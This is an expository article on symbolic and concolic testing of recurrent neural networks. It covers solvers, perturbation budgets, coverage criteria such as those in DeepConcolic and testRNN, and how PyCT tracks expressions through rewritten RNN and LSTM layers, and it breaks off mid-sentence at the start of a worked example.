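# Symbolic and constraint-based testing of recurrent neural networks

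## Recurrent networks, symbolic execution and constraint solvers

Symbolic testing of a recurrent neural network uses a constraint solver to search for inputs on which the network fails. The tester treats a few input values as unknowns, writes the network's computation as formulas over them, and has the solver look for values that would change the course of the computation. The technique comes from ordinary software testing, where the unknowns are function arguments and the failures are crashes. In 2018 researchers, including the group behind the tool DeepConcolic, began to apply it to neural networks. The literature on recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, is still small. Its central work is *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* by Yu, Chi and Chen (2024), which extends PyCT, a testing tool for Python programs, to recurrent layers.

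### The networks

A feedforward network takes in its whole input at once. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence of vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ one step at a time and passes a vector of its own, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest kind updates the hidden state by

$$h_t = \tanh(x_t W_{xh} + h_{t-1} W_{hh} + b_h).$$

The matrix $W_{xh}$ holds the weights on the current input, $W_{hh}$ holds the weights on the previous hidden state, and $b_h$ holds a constant offset for each unit. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. It goes through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1. The weights stay the same at every step, and $h_0$ is normally a vector of zeros.

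Yu and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand, with two input values per step and two hidden units. For the first input (0.2, 0.4), the pre-activation of the first unit is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.34, and that of the second is 0.304. The update equation applies tanh to these sums, giving a hidden state of about (0.327, 0.295). Their walk-through instead carries the raw sums into the second step and applies tanh only at the end, which makes the example easier than a real RNN.

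To classify a sequence, the network feeds its last hidden state to an ordinary layer that computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. One of the networks that Yu and colleagues trained reads a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit one row per time step. It has 32 hidden units and 2,282 parameters and classified 96.5% of the test images correctly.

Simple RNNs are hard to train on long sequences, because the signal that adjusts the weights tends to fade on its way back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent design that counters this. Besides the hidden state it carries a cell state $C_t$, and three gates regulate what enters the cell state, what stays in it and what leaves it:

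$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) \\
\tilde{C}_t &= \tanh(W_C [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_C) \\
C_t &= f_t \times C_{t-1} + i_t \times \tilde{C}_t \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) \\
h_t &= o_t \times \tanh(C_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and × multiplies entry by entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ has the same S shape as tanh, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying by a gate scales each entry by a fraction.

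The forget gate $f_t$ is the fraction of the old cell state that the cell keeps. The candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ is new content, computed much as a simple RNN computes its hidden state, and the input gate $i_t$ is the fraction of it that is added to the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ scales the tanh of the new cell state to give the hidden state, which is passed to the rest of the network. Suppose one unit has an old cell value of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4. The new cell value is 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, and with an output gate of 0.5 the hidden value is 0.5 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.46. The hidden value always lies between −1 and 1, but the cell value can fall outside that range.

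### Symbolic execution on a small program

The testing method is easiest to see on a program that has nothing to do with neural networks. The following lines adapt an example by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), one of the founding papers of the field:

```
if x != y:
    if 2*x == x + 10:
        fail()
```

The program crashes when x is 10 and y is any other value. A tester who draws 32-bit integers at random has a one in $2^{32}$ chance per draw of hitting that value of x. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem in security in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*. A backdoor in a login routine may open only for very specific inputs, so ruling it out requires searching the input space systematically.

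Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols, say $x_0$ and $y_0$, in place of numbers. Each variable then holds an expression over the symbols, and each branch contributes a condition on them. The conjunction of the conditions along one route through the program is the path condition. The three lines above have three paths:

- $x_0 = y_0$, where the program skips everything;
- $x_0 \neq y_0 \wedge 2x_0 \neq x_0 + 10$, where it enters the outer branch only;
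- $x_0 \neq y_0 \wedge 2x_0 = x_0 + 10$, where it crashes.

A path condition describes every input that takes the path. The tester needs only one of these inputs for a test, and can use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to find it. The solver takes a logical combination of statements from a mathematical theory, such as linear arithmetic over the integers, and looks for values that make the whole combination true.

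The solver returns one of three answers. "Satisfiable" comes with a solution, such as $x_0 = 10$, $y_0 = 3$ for the crashing path. "Unsatisfiable" means that no solution exists. If the program also tested x < 0 just before the crash, the path on which that test succeeds would require $x_0$ to be both 10 and negative, so no input could follow it. "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without deciding, either because its procedures do not cover the formula or because time ran out. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026), a recent extension of PyCT for ordinary Python functions, allows its solver 15 seconds per formula.

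Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s. According to the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), SMT solvers made it practical, and controlling its complexity remains the recurring problem. A second development, at least as important for neural networks, was to run the program on concrete values as well as symbols.

### The concolic loop

Concolic testing, whose name blends "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on concrete values while also tracking the symbolic expressions. When Godefroid and colleagues ran their tool on the example above, the loop went as follows.

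1. Choose a concrete input. The tool's random first guess was x = 269167349, y = 889801541.
2. Run the program on it. Next to every value that depends on the input, store an expression for that value in terms of $x_0$ and $y_0$.
3. At each branch, go where the concrete values lead and record the condition that held. This run recorded $x_0 \neq y_0$ and then $2x_0 \neq x_0 + 10$.
4. Build formulas for paths not yet taken: keep the conditions up to some branch and negate the one at that branch. From recorded conditions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ this gives $\phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{i-1} \wedge \neg\phi_i$ for each $i$. Negating the last condition here yields $x_0 \neq y_0 \wedge 2x_0 = x_0 + 10$.
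5. Pass one of these formulas to the solver. If it is unsatisfiable, drop it. If the answer is "unknown", that path stays unexplored unless the tool has some other way to reach it. If it is satisfiable, the solution becomes the next input, in this case x = 10 with y as before.
6. Run the program on the new input, check whether it fails, and collect the conditions of the new path. Stop at a failure, when no formulas remain, or when the time budget runs out.

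The second run crashed. Because this was a real execution, the crash shows that the input triggers the failure, whether or not the symbolic reasoning was sound.

The concrete run also helps when a formula is too hard for the solver. The review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* gives the example of a program that checks whether x equals y² mod 50 and, if so, whether x > y + 10. With the input x = 22, y = 7, the first check fails, and to get past it the tool must solve $x_0 = (y_0 \cdot y_0) \bmod 50$. A solver limited to linear arithmetic cannot handle this formula, so purely symbolic execution would stop there. A concolic tool can instead replace $y_0$ with 7, its value in the concrete run. The formula becomes $x_0 = 49$, and the next input is x = 49, y = 7.

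Replacing a symbolic expression with its current value is called concretisation, and it can make the tool miss feasible paths. With y fixed at 7, x must be 49 to pass the first test, and because 49 is larger than 17, the second test always succeeds. The tool will therefore not find the path on which the second test fails from this point, although x = 1, y = 1 takes it. After a concretisation, an "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the simplified formula, so it does not prove that the program has no such path.

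When a program multiplies two expressions that both depend on the input, the tool built by Godefroid and colleagues falls back on the concrete product and clears a flag. The tool can report that it has explored every feasible path only if its flags are still set when the search ends. An LSTM gate multiplies two input-dependent quantities at every step.

### Adversarial examples, testing and verification

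Neural networks seldom crash, so testers usually look for adversarial examples instead. An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from one the network classifies correctly but receives a different label. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that the change may be too small for a person to notice. Yu and colleagues use a simple version of this criterion. Given a network $N$ and an original input $X$, they look for an $X'$ with $N(X') \neq N(X)$, where $X'$ may differ from $X$ only at positions chosen beforehand. They do not need the true label, because they check only whether the prediction changes.

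Verification aims to determine, with a guarantee, whether any adversarial example exists within a stated region around the input. The strictest methods either prove that there is none or return one as a counterexample, while weaker methods give proven bounds or a statistical margin of error. Testing runs the network on many well-chosen inputs to look for failures. Huang and colleagues present it as a complement to verification that needs less computation. Verification is typically NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, so the running time of every known algorithm grows very quickly with problem size in the worst case. The verifiers of 2018 could handle only small networks or had to rely on approximations. Testing can handle larger networks because it doesn't have to prove that no failure exists.

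An adversarial example found by a test run is conclusive, and anyone with the network can confirm it by running the network on that input. If the search finds no adversarial example, one may still exist.

Concolic testing uses the same tools as verification, including a solver, but covering every path does not always amount to a proof. It does for the three-line program, because the crash is on a path of its own. In a network, thousands of inputs can follow one path through the code and still receive different labels, so one test per path establishes nothing about the other inputs on that path. The tester has to add the change of label to the formula as a condition or rely on new paths happening to produce new labels.

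### Why recurrent networks are difficult

Concolic testing finds new inputs by negating branch conditions recorded in earlier runs, but a tanh network has almost no branches that depend on the input. The code that evaluates a simple RNN on a sequence of fixed length consists of loops, multiplications, additions and calls to tanh, and it executes the same instructions for every input until the end, where the program picks the largest score. That final comparison is the only condition the tool can negate, and its symbolic expression contains the entire network.

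In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) had named three obstacles for neural networks in general: the lack of branching, strong nonlinearity (for which they considered the available solvers poorly developed), and size. They avoided the first two by using only feedforward networks with the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is equivalent to an if-statement, so each path through such a network fixes which units are on. Along that path, the output scores are linear in the input, which suits a solver well.

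Their tool could then keep an image on its original execution path, make one pixel symbolic and solve for a value that changed the label. In one case, it found that turning a single pixel black changed the label from "3" to "8". However, they report that building the path condition for a single path could take considerable time, and that even a condition with just one symbolic variable could be difficult for the solver.

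Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves with no such corner, and a recurrent network applies them repeatedly to its own earlier results. This creates three obstacles to testing such a network symbolically.

**State.** The two-step example of Yu and colleagues has one symbolic value $x$, and it sits in the second and last step. The first hidden state is therefore a plain constant, and the pre-activation of the first unit comes out as the linear expression $1.028 + 0.1x$. Now move the unknown to the first value of the first step, leave all the other numbers alone, and apply the update equation as it stands. The same pre-activation becomes

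$$\tanh(0.1x + 0.32) + 2\tanh(0.02x + 0.3).$$

A third step would wrap this in another tanh and combine it with its neighbour. In the digit classifier, an unknown in the first row of the image passes through 28 layers of tanh before it reaches a score. Each expression at one step contains all 32 expressions from the step before, so substituting them in would multiply the number of terms by up to 32 at each step. This difficulty does not arise in the published walk-through, partly because of where it places the unknown and partly because it leaves out the tanh between steps.

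Gated recurrent networks use sigmoid and tanh, which both contain the exponential function. Yu and colleagues report that when a symbolic value reaches Python's exponential function in PyCT, it becomes a constant and produces no further conditions. In a feedforward network this affects the later layers, while in a recurrent network it can affect the rest of the sequence, because a hidden state that becomes constant at step 1 carries no symbolic record of the first input into step 2.

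The LSTM trained on the same digits also multiplies values by gates. It has 16 units, so classifying one image takes 28 × 16 × 5 = 2,240 evaluations of sigmoid or tanh and 1,344 gate multiplications. Once the unknowns have entered the hidden state, both factors in each multiplication generally depend on them, so a tool built for linear arithmetic has to fall back on concrete values.

A solver that works with real numbers treats them exactly, but the network uses floating-point numbers, which are binary numbers of limited length, and rounds after every operation. In the two-step example, the formula $1.028 + 0.1x = 0$ has the solution $x = -10.28$. None of these three decimals has an exact binary representation, so the program may compute a tiny nonzero value for the left-hand side at that input and take the other branch. When rounding makes a solver-generated input leave its predicted path,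 this is called a divergence. In a recurrent network, the rounding error of each step enters the hidden state and carries over into the next step.

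## Setting the test objective and the perturbation budget

Testers of neural networks have given solvers two kinds of objective. One is a label flip, where the solver looks for an input close to the original that the network classifies differently. The other is coverage, where the solver looks for an input that puts the network into an internal state no earlier test has reached. The choice of objective determines the formula the solver receives and how useful a solution is.

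### A label flip within a budget

A change in the network's label is a fault only if the correct label has stayed the same. Checking this by hand is impractical for thousands of generated inputs, so the tester sets a perturbation budget, which limits how far an input may differ from the original, and assumes that the correct label stays the same within it.

Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, write the budget as a predicate $\Gamma$ that the solver must satisfy along with the path condition. They test transformers, which process the steps of a sequence together instead of one after another, but the predicate concerns only the input and works equally well for an RNN. Let $a_{t,j}$ be entry $j$ of the original input at step $t$, and let $S$ be the set of entries that the tester frees. Then

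$$\Gamma(x; a) \;=\; \bigwedge_{(t,j)\notin S} x_{t,j} = a_{t,j} \;\;\wedge \bigwedge_{(t,j)\in S} \ell_{t,j} \le x_{t,j} \le u_{t,j}.$$

The equations fix every unselected entry at its original value, and the inequalities bound the rest. Hong and colleagues use colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, scaled between 0 and 1. Their "one-pixel" budget lets only one of these values vary, over the whole interval. A tester who also wants the change to be small, say at most $\varepsilon$ per value, can set $\ell = \max(0, a - \varepsilon)$ and $u = \min(1, a + \varepsilon)$.

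The flip itself is a condition on the output scores. If $c$ is the predicted class of the original and $s_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$, the full query is

$$\Gamma(x; a) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{k \neq c} s_k(x) > s_c(x).$$

For ten digits, the second part has nine inequalities, each containing the whole network. Hong and colleagues leave this part out of the formula. Their tool sends the solver a path condition and $\Gamma$, then runs the original model on the solution to check whether the label has changed.

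A flip confirmed in this way may turn a wrong label into the right one. Hong and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images without removing those the model already misclassified, so they describe their results as a study of label changes. A tester looking for errors should start from inputs the network classifies correctly.

The bounds in $\Gamma$ keep the solver from returning useless inputs. In the two-step example of Yu and colleagues, solving the condition $1.028 + 0.1x = 0$, which comes from PyCT's rewritten tanh, changes $x$ from −0.8 to −10.28. Because $x$ is an abstract sequence entry there, the new value is allowed, though far from the original. If $x$ were a pixel scaled to between 0 and 1, no image could contain that value, and a changed label would not show how the network behaves on images. Adding $0 \le x \le 1$ keeps the left-hand side between 1.028 and 1.128, so the solver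 returns "unsatisfiable" and the tool moves to another branch.

Bounds can remove much of the queue. Of the first five conditions that PyCT queues for this unit, four can be satisfied only if $x \le -10.28$ or $x \ge 19.72$. Limiting $x$ to between −1 and 1 leaves only the condition that amounts to $x > -0.28$.

A value inside the bounds may still not be a valid pixel. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a scaled pixel has to be a multiple of 1/255. A solver that works with real numbers might return 0.5003, and rounding that to 128/255 could undo the change in the network's prediction. The tester can either require $x = k/255$ for a whole number $k$, which mixes integers and reals in one formula, or round the solution and run the network again to check it.

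A tester can also use the number of possible inputs to decide when a solver is worth using. One free pixel has 256 possible values, and the tester can run the network on all of them. Two free pixels have 65,536 combinations, and four have more than four billion.

The choice of $S$ also matters, and a 28 × 28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels to choose from. A constraint that at most three of the equations $x_{t,j} = a_{t,j}$ fail can leave the choice to the solver, but the solver then has to search those sets as well as the values. Yu and colleagues choose the positions beforehand using SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to the prediction, but a failed search then gives no information about the positions left out.

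### Coverage requirements in DeepConcolic

Coverage comes from software testing, where it measures the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Code that no test has run may contain faults that the tests could not have revealed. The simplest counterpart for networks is neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test activates.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built DeepConcolic around such targets. It accepts them as formulas in quantified linear arithmetic over rationals. "Quantified" means that a formula can begin with "there is an input $x$ such that", and "linear" means that the rest compares sums of multiples of the network's values. For unit $i$ in layer $k$, with pre-activation $u_{k,i}[x]$, neuron coverage requires

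$$\exists x.\; u_{k,i}[x] \ge 0.$$

Each hidden unit has one such requirement, and the coverage of a test suite is the fraction of requirements it satisfies. The same notation can express stricter criteria. Sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which a unit and a second unit in the next layer both change sign, while every other unit in the first unit's layer keeps its sign. Such a pair shows that the first unit can affect the second on its own.

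DeepConcolic can start from a single input. It then repeats four steps:

1. Remove the requirements that the existing tests satisfy.
2. Find the unmet requirement that is nearest to being satisfied. For neuron coverage, this is the inactive unit with the highest pre-activation on any existing test, after scaling each layer. The scaling matters because layers differ in range: a value of −2 in a layer that reaches down to −100 is closer to activation than −1 in a layer that reaches down to −10.
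3. Solve for a new input, starting from the test that came nearest. A linear program keeps all units in earlier layers on or off as they were in that test, switches the target unit on, and minimises the distance to the test.
4. Add the solution to the suite if it is a valid input. If the attempts exceed the allowed cost, record the requirement as failed.

The concrete runs in the second step give the solver one on-off pattern that is already close to the goal, so it doesn't have to search through all of them. DeepConcolic looks for adversarial examples in a separate check that compares the labels of nearby inputs, so any it finds are a by-product of the search.

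The third step relies on ReLU networks being linear once their on-off pattern is fixed. A tanh unit is still nonlinear when its sign is fixed, so the linear program has no direct equivalent in a tanh RNN or an LSTM. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), DeepConcolic could still test only feedforward classifiers three years later.

### Coverage of LSTM states

Neuron coverage also does not account for the order of events, which recurrent networks are designed to process. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines three coverage criteria for LSTMs and implements them in a tool called testRNN.

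The criteria summarise each state vector by a few numbers. Let $\xi_t^+$ be the sum of the positive entries of the hidden state $h_t$ and $\xi_t^-$ the sum of its negative entries. The overall level is $\xi_t = |\xi_t^+ + \xi_t^-|$, and the change since the previous step is

$$\Delta\xi_t = |\xi_t^+ - \xi_{t-1}^+| + |\xi_t^- - \xi_{t-1}^-|.$$

For a gate, the summary can be the average of its entries. In the first two criteria, $N$ rescales a summary so that its smallest value on the training data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1.

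- Boundary coverage requires an extreme value at each step of a chosen stretch: $N(v_t) \ge \alpha_{\max}$ or $N(v_t) \le \alpha_{\min}$, where $v_t$ is the chosen summary. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the average forget gate with $\alpha_{\max} = 0.8$, so a test had to make the LSTM keep an unusually large part of its old cell state.
- Stepwise coverage requires a large change at each step: $N(\Delta\xi_t) \ge \alpha_{SC}$, with a threshold of 0.6 in the experiments. In a network that rated film reviews, words such as "horrible" and "fun" caused larger changes than "movie" or "had".
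- Temporal coverage concerns the shape of the curve $\xi_t$ over several steps. The tool cuts the curve into $w$ segments, averages each, standardises the averages and replaces each one by a letter for its range. Every possible word of $w$ letters is a requirement. With five segments and three letters there are $3^5 = 243$ words.

testRNN tries to meet these requirements by mutation, without a solver. For images it adds random noise. When random changes stop raising the coverage, a genetic search takes over: it ranks the candidates by their distance from an unmet requirement, for example $\alpha_{SC} - N(\Delta\xi_t)$, keeps the best few, mutates them and repeats.

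This targeted search was a later addition. When Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the tool in *testRNN*, they deliberately avoided using the metrics as targets, so that the tests would not be tailored to score well on them. By contrast, *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) targeted coverage from the start, optimising two of its own coverage metrics for recurrent states together with a measure of inconsistency between the states.

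A solver could pursue the same targets. Take boundary coverage of the level $\xi_t$. The positive and negative entries together add up to the sum of all entries, so $\xi_t = |\sum_j h_t(j)|$. If $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest levels on the training data, the requirement $N(\xi_t) \ge \alpha_{\max}$ becomes

$$\sum_j h_t(j) \ge \theta \;\;\vee\;\; \sum_j h_t(j) \le -\theta, \qquad \theta = m + \alpha_{\max}(M - m).$$

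Suppose an LSTM has 16 units, the training levels run from 0 to 10, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.8. Then $\theta = 8$, and the entries of $h_t$ must average at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The tester adds this condition to $\Gamma$ and the LSTM equations for steps 1 to $t$.

The target is linear in $h_t$, but the equations that connect $h_t$ to the input are difficult because they contain sigmoids, tanhs and gate products. The query ends at step $t$ and leaves out the output layer, so a target at step 4 of a 28-step sequence needs far fewer equations than a label flip. Stepwise coverage would be harder to solve for because it also depends on the sign of every entry at steps $t-1$ and $t$. The tester could fix these signs to those of a concrete run, much as DeepConcolic fixes its on-off pattern.

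### The dispute over coverage

Reaching new states is useful only if new states are related to failures. Early work adopted this assumption from software testing, but the evidence from later experiments is mostly against it. Li and colleagues (2019) concluded that high-coverage tests found many errors largely because their generators already targeted adversarial examples. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and misclassification. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds that coverage criteria generally correlate with one another but hardly at all with robustness measures.

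Sign-sign coverage, one of DeepConcolic's own criteria, did no better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for one image network. The correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial inputs was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. Using coverage as a guide can even be counterproductive. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer test inputs when they took neuron coverage into account.

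Yan and colleagues (2024) did find that surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a network's activations are compared with those on its training data, correlated with error detection. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested 210 combinations of model, criterion and test-set size, with two forms of surprise coverage among its seven criteria, and its results supported the critics.

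Huang and colleagues reply that a coverage metric need not correlate with adversarial examples, which are only one type of defect. They see the purpose of coverage as spreading natural-looking tests over the network's behaviour to expose different kinds of fault. An attack method may instead return many adversarial examples from one small region. Their experiments offer some support for this view, because coverage was hard to raise even with thousands of tests when all the starting inputs came from one class.

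This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of variety, but it means dropping the claim that higher coverage indicates a more robust network. Even the link with variety is uncertain for older criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that many of them respond neither to functional diversity nor to a test suite's ability to detect defects.

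In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers and largely agree with the critics. They find weak links between structural coverage and errors, robustness or fairness, and call for metrics that suit the aim of the test, such as ones that focus on parts of the model sensitive to small input changes. They also note that most of the research concerns image networks and little of it covers recurrent networks. The negative results are therefore more direct evidence against neuron coverage than against testRNN's criteria.

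A label flip is the better objective when compute is limited and the solver needs a lot of it, because each solution is itself a failure. Coverage can still show which time steps or memory patterns the tests have never exercised.

### Text and other discrete inputs

The predicate $\Gamma$ relies on small changes to input values, which are not possible for words. A text network first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. In the film-review network that Huang and colleagues tested, a review of 500 words becomes 500 vectors of 32 numbers each. If the tester lets the solver change the numbers in one vector, the solver treats them as real variables and may return a vector that does not correspond to any word.

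A solver that searches over embeddings can find a failing input that no one could type. Suppose a vocabulary has two-number embeddings, with "good" at (0.8, 0.1), "fine" at (0.5, 0.3) and "bad" at (−0.7, 0.2). Starting from "good", the solver finds that changing the embedding to (0.1, 0.2) flips the label. No word has this embedding. The closest word is "fine", and replacing "good" with "fine" may well leave the network's label unchanged.

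The cheapest remedy is to replace the solver's vector by the nearest word and rerun the network, keeping the result only if the label still changes. This often wastes the solver's work, because the formula guaranteed nothing about the nearest word. A stricter method writes the vocabulary into the budget. If $E(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$ and $W_t$ is the set of words allowed at step $t$, the bounds for that step give way to

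$$\bigvee_{w \in W_t} x_t = E(w).$$

Every solution is then a real text. The formula grows with the number of allowed words, so the tester will want short lists. Short lists also help keep the original label correct. A solver that can choose from the whole dictionary may replace "good" with "bad" in a review, and the network's classification should then change. As with pixels, the tester should first count the possible inputs. Ten alternatives at each of three positions make 1,000 texts, so the tester can run the network on each one instead of using a solver.

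testRNN avoids embeddings altogether and mutates the words themselves by replacing them with synonyms or by inserting, swapping and deleting words at random. Huang and colleagues state that these operations preserve the meaning, but that is doubtful for deletion, since removing "not" can reverse a sentence. Insertion and deletion are also awkward for a solver, because they shift every later word to a different time step.

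Some discrete inputs can be changed more safely. One of their networks predicts a chemical property from a SMILES string, a line of text that describes a molecule. The same molecule has many such strings, because its atoms can be listed in different orders. The tool rewrites the string in another order, so the correct prediction stays the same and no distance limit is needed. In a solver-based test, the alternative strings could replace the word lists as a finite set of permitted inputs.

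## Rewriting the network as a program that can be executed symbolically

To find a label flip or a new internal state, a solver needs the network's values as formulas over the free inputs. A concolic tester gets these formulas by running the network as an ordinary program, one addition or multiplication at a time. Machine-learning libraries do not run networks this way, so the tester has to rewrite the layers first.

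### ReLU networks as branching programs

Gopinath and colleagues did this in 2018 with DeepCheck, the tool that changed a network's classification of an image from "3" to "8" by altering one pixel. DeepCheck translates a feedforward ReLU network into a program of loops, assignments and if-statements. For each unit, the program adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and the bias, then applies ReLU with an if-statement. The translation stops before softmax, the function that turns the final scores into probabilities without changing their order. The stated goal is that $NN(x) = P(x)$ for every input $x$, where $NN$ is the network and $P$ is the program.

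Each path through the program makes every output an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units $\max(0, 2x-1)$ and $\max(0, 1-x)$, and an output $y$ equal to the first unit plus three times the second. It has three feasible paths:

- for $x \le 1/2$, only the second unit is on and $y = 3 - 3x$;
- for $1/2 < x < 1$, both are on and $y = 2 - x$;
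- for $x \ge 1$, only the first is on and $y = 2x - 1$.

No input turns both units off, because $x$ would have to be at most 1/2 and at least 1.

DeepCheck works out the coefficients during a concrete run, without a solver. It stores an array with one coefficient per pixel alongside each unit's value, and sets the array to zero when the unit is off. At the end of the run, the arrays show how strongly each pixel affects each class score on this path. Multiplying each coefficient by its pixel's value gives a score for ranking the pixels. For the image of the "3", only one pixel could flip the label on its own, and it ranked 21st. A scan from the top left corner took 346 attempts to reach it.

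When DeepCheck tests whether changing one pixel can flip the label, all the solver's conditions are linear in one unknown. It found at least one such pixel in each of ten training images, and 47 in an image of a "7". Because DeepCheck keeps the execution path fixed, it misses any flip that requires a unit to switch on or off.

Sigmoid and tanh do not fit this scheme, because they have no branches and no fixed coefficient can describe their curves. Near a pre-activation of 0, tanh rises about as fast as its input, but near 3 it rises only about a hundredth as fast.

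Yu and colleagues insert if-statements into their tanh function by hand. The function checks whether the pre-activation equals 0, is at least 3 or is at most −3, then evaluates the same formula in every case. These branches give PyCT conditions to negate, but they do not simplify the function. A path through a ReLU network determines which affine function each unit computes, whereas a path through this tanh only restricts the pre-activation to an interval. Even if the pre-activation is known to lie between 0 and 1, the output can be anywhere between 0 and 0.76.

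### How PyCT tracks expressions

PyCT appeared in 2021 as a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs. In a sample run from its code repository, it calls a string function with two empty strings, which leaves one line unexecuted. The solver first produces the input "ggg", which also misses the line, and then "ADBECggg", which reaches it.

PyCT runs the Python program directly, without translating it into another language. Hong and colleagues describe how it replaces selected inputs with objects that hold a pair $\langle c, \varphi \rangle$, where $c$ is the current number and $\varphi$ is an expression over the input variables. When Python evaluates `a * b`, it calls a multiplication method from the type of one of the operands. PyCT overloads such methods, supplying its own versions for its own type. Each version computes the ordinary result and, if the solver supports the operation, also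 builds the matching expression.

The following simplified sketch shows the principle for operations between a tracked value and an ordinary number:

```
class Tracked:
    def __init__(self, val, exp):
        self.val = val
        self.exp = exp

    def __mul__(self, w):
        return Tracked(self.val * w, f"({self.exp} * {w})")

    def __add__(self, c):
        return Tracked(self.val + c, f"({self.exp} + {c})")

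    __rmul__ = __mul__
    __radd__ = __add__

    def __gt__(self, c):
        taken = self.val > c
        record(f"{self.exp} > {c}", taken)
        return taken
```

The two lines in the middle handle expressions where the ordinary number comes first, such as `0.1 * x`. If `x` is `Tracked(-0.8, "x")`, then `0.1 * x + 0.2` has the value 0.12 and the expression `((x * 0.1) + 0.2)`. At the test `if 0.1 * x + 0.2 > 1`, the program takes the false branch, as it would for the plain number, and `record` stores the condition with its outcome.

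PyCT negates each stored condition in the usual way and queues the resulting formula for the solver. The program under test needs no changes, as long as every operation between input and output uses the overloaded methods.

### Where library calls break the tracking

A network in Keras, a Python library for neural networks, does not meet that requirement. A tensor library stores inputs and weights in arrays of plain numbers, which have no place for an expression next to each number. It passes these arrays to compiled code, so Python makes a single call for a whole matrix multiplication, and the thousands of scalar multiplications inside it never reach PyCT's methods. Yu and colleagues state that Keras cannot compute with concolic variables.

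The problem affects calls to outside code in general. *Concolic Testing with Profiler*, a proposal for extending PyCT, describes a login function that passes a password to a library hash function. The concolic engine has no expression for the hash, so the symbolic password becomes a constant and PyCT cannot explore paths that depend on it. The paper proposes running separate concolic tests on the unsupported functions.

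Such a loss is easy to overlook in a neural network because the number remains correct. The program returns the right label without an error, and the only symptom may be a queue with few or no formulas.

### The recurrent layers as loops

Yu and colleagues avoid the matrix calls by writing every layer in built-in Python. Their simple RNN layer computes one time step as follows, with variable names changed slightly:

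```
def rnn_step(x, h_prev, W_xh, W_hh, b):
    h = [0.0] * len(b)
    for i in range(len(b)):
        s = 0
        for j in range(len(h_prev)):
            s += h_prev[j] * W_hh[j][i]
        for j in range(len(x)):
            s += x[j] * W_xh[j][i]
        s += b[i]
        h[i] = tanh(s)
    return h
```

The outer loop runs over the hidden units. For each unit, the first inner loop adds the contribution of the previous hidden state, and the second adds the contribution of the current input. An outer program calls the function once per time step and passes the returned list back in as `h_prev`.

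The LSTM layer follows the same pattern, with four running sums per unit for the input gate, forget gate, output gate and candidate. It keeps the weights on the input and on the previous hidden state in separate matrices, whereas the usual equations concatenate the two vectors. After the biases are added, a final loop applies the activation functions and combines the results into $C_t$ and $h_t$, one unit at a time. The function returns both because the next step needs them.

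None of these loops adds a condition to the queue, because their lengths depend on the size of the network and not on the input values. All the conditions come from tests inside tanh, sigmoid and the exponential function that both call. The tester who writes those functions therefore decides which conditions reach the solver.

The transformer that Hong and colleagues rewrote shows the same dependence on coding style. Most conditions in its attention layers come from a loop that finds the largest entry in a row of scores, which programmers include only to keep the exponentials in softmax from growing too large. In a toy example with a free variable $v$, initially 2, one such comparison gave the condition $12 > 6v + 6$. The solver returned $v = -3$, and the label changed from 9 to 8.

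Scalar loops are also slow. The digit RNN's recurrent layer performs 32 × (32 + 28) = 1,920 multiplications per time step, or 53,760 per image, which Python can handle. The film-review LSTM has 100 units and reads 500 steps of 32 numbers, so one review takes about 26 million multiplications. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 890 seconds for a single pass with one free value and 20,798 seconds, nearly six hours, with ten. Both cases require the same number of multiplications, so most of the added time must come from the symbolic expressions.

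### The two-step example in full

The small network of Yu and colleagues shows what the rewritten program gives to the solver. Its parameters are

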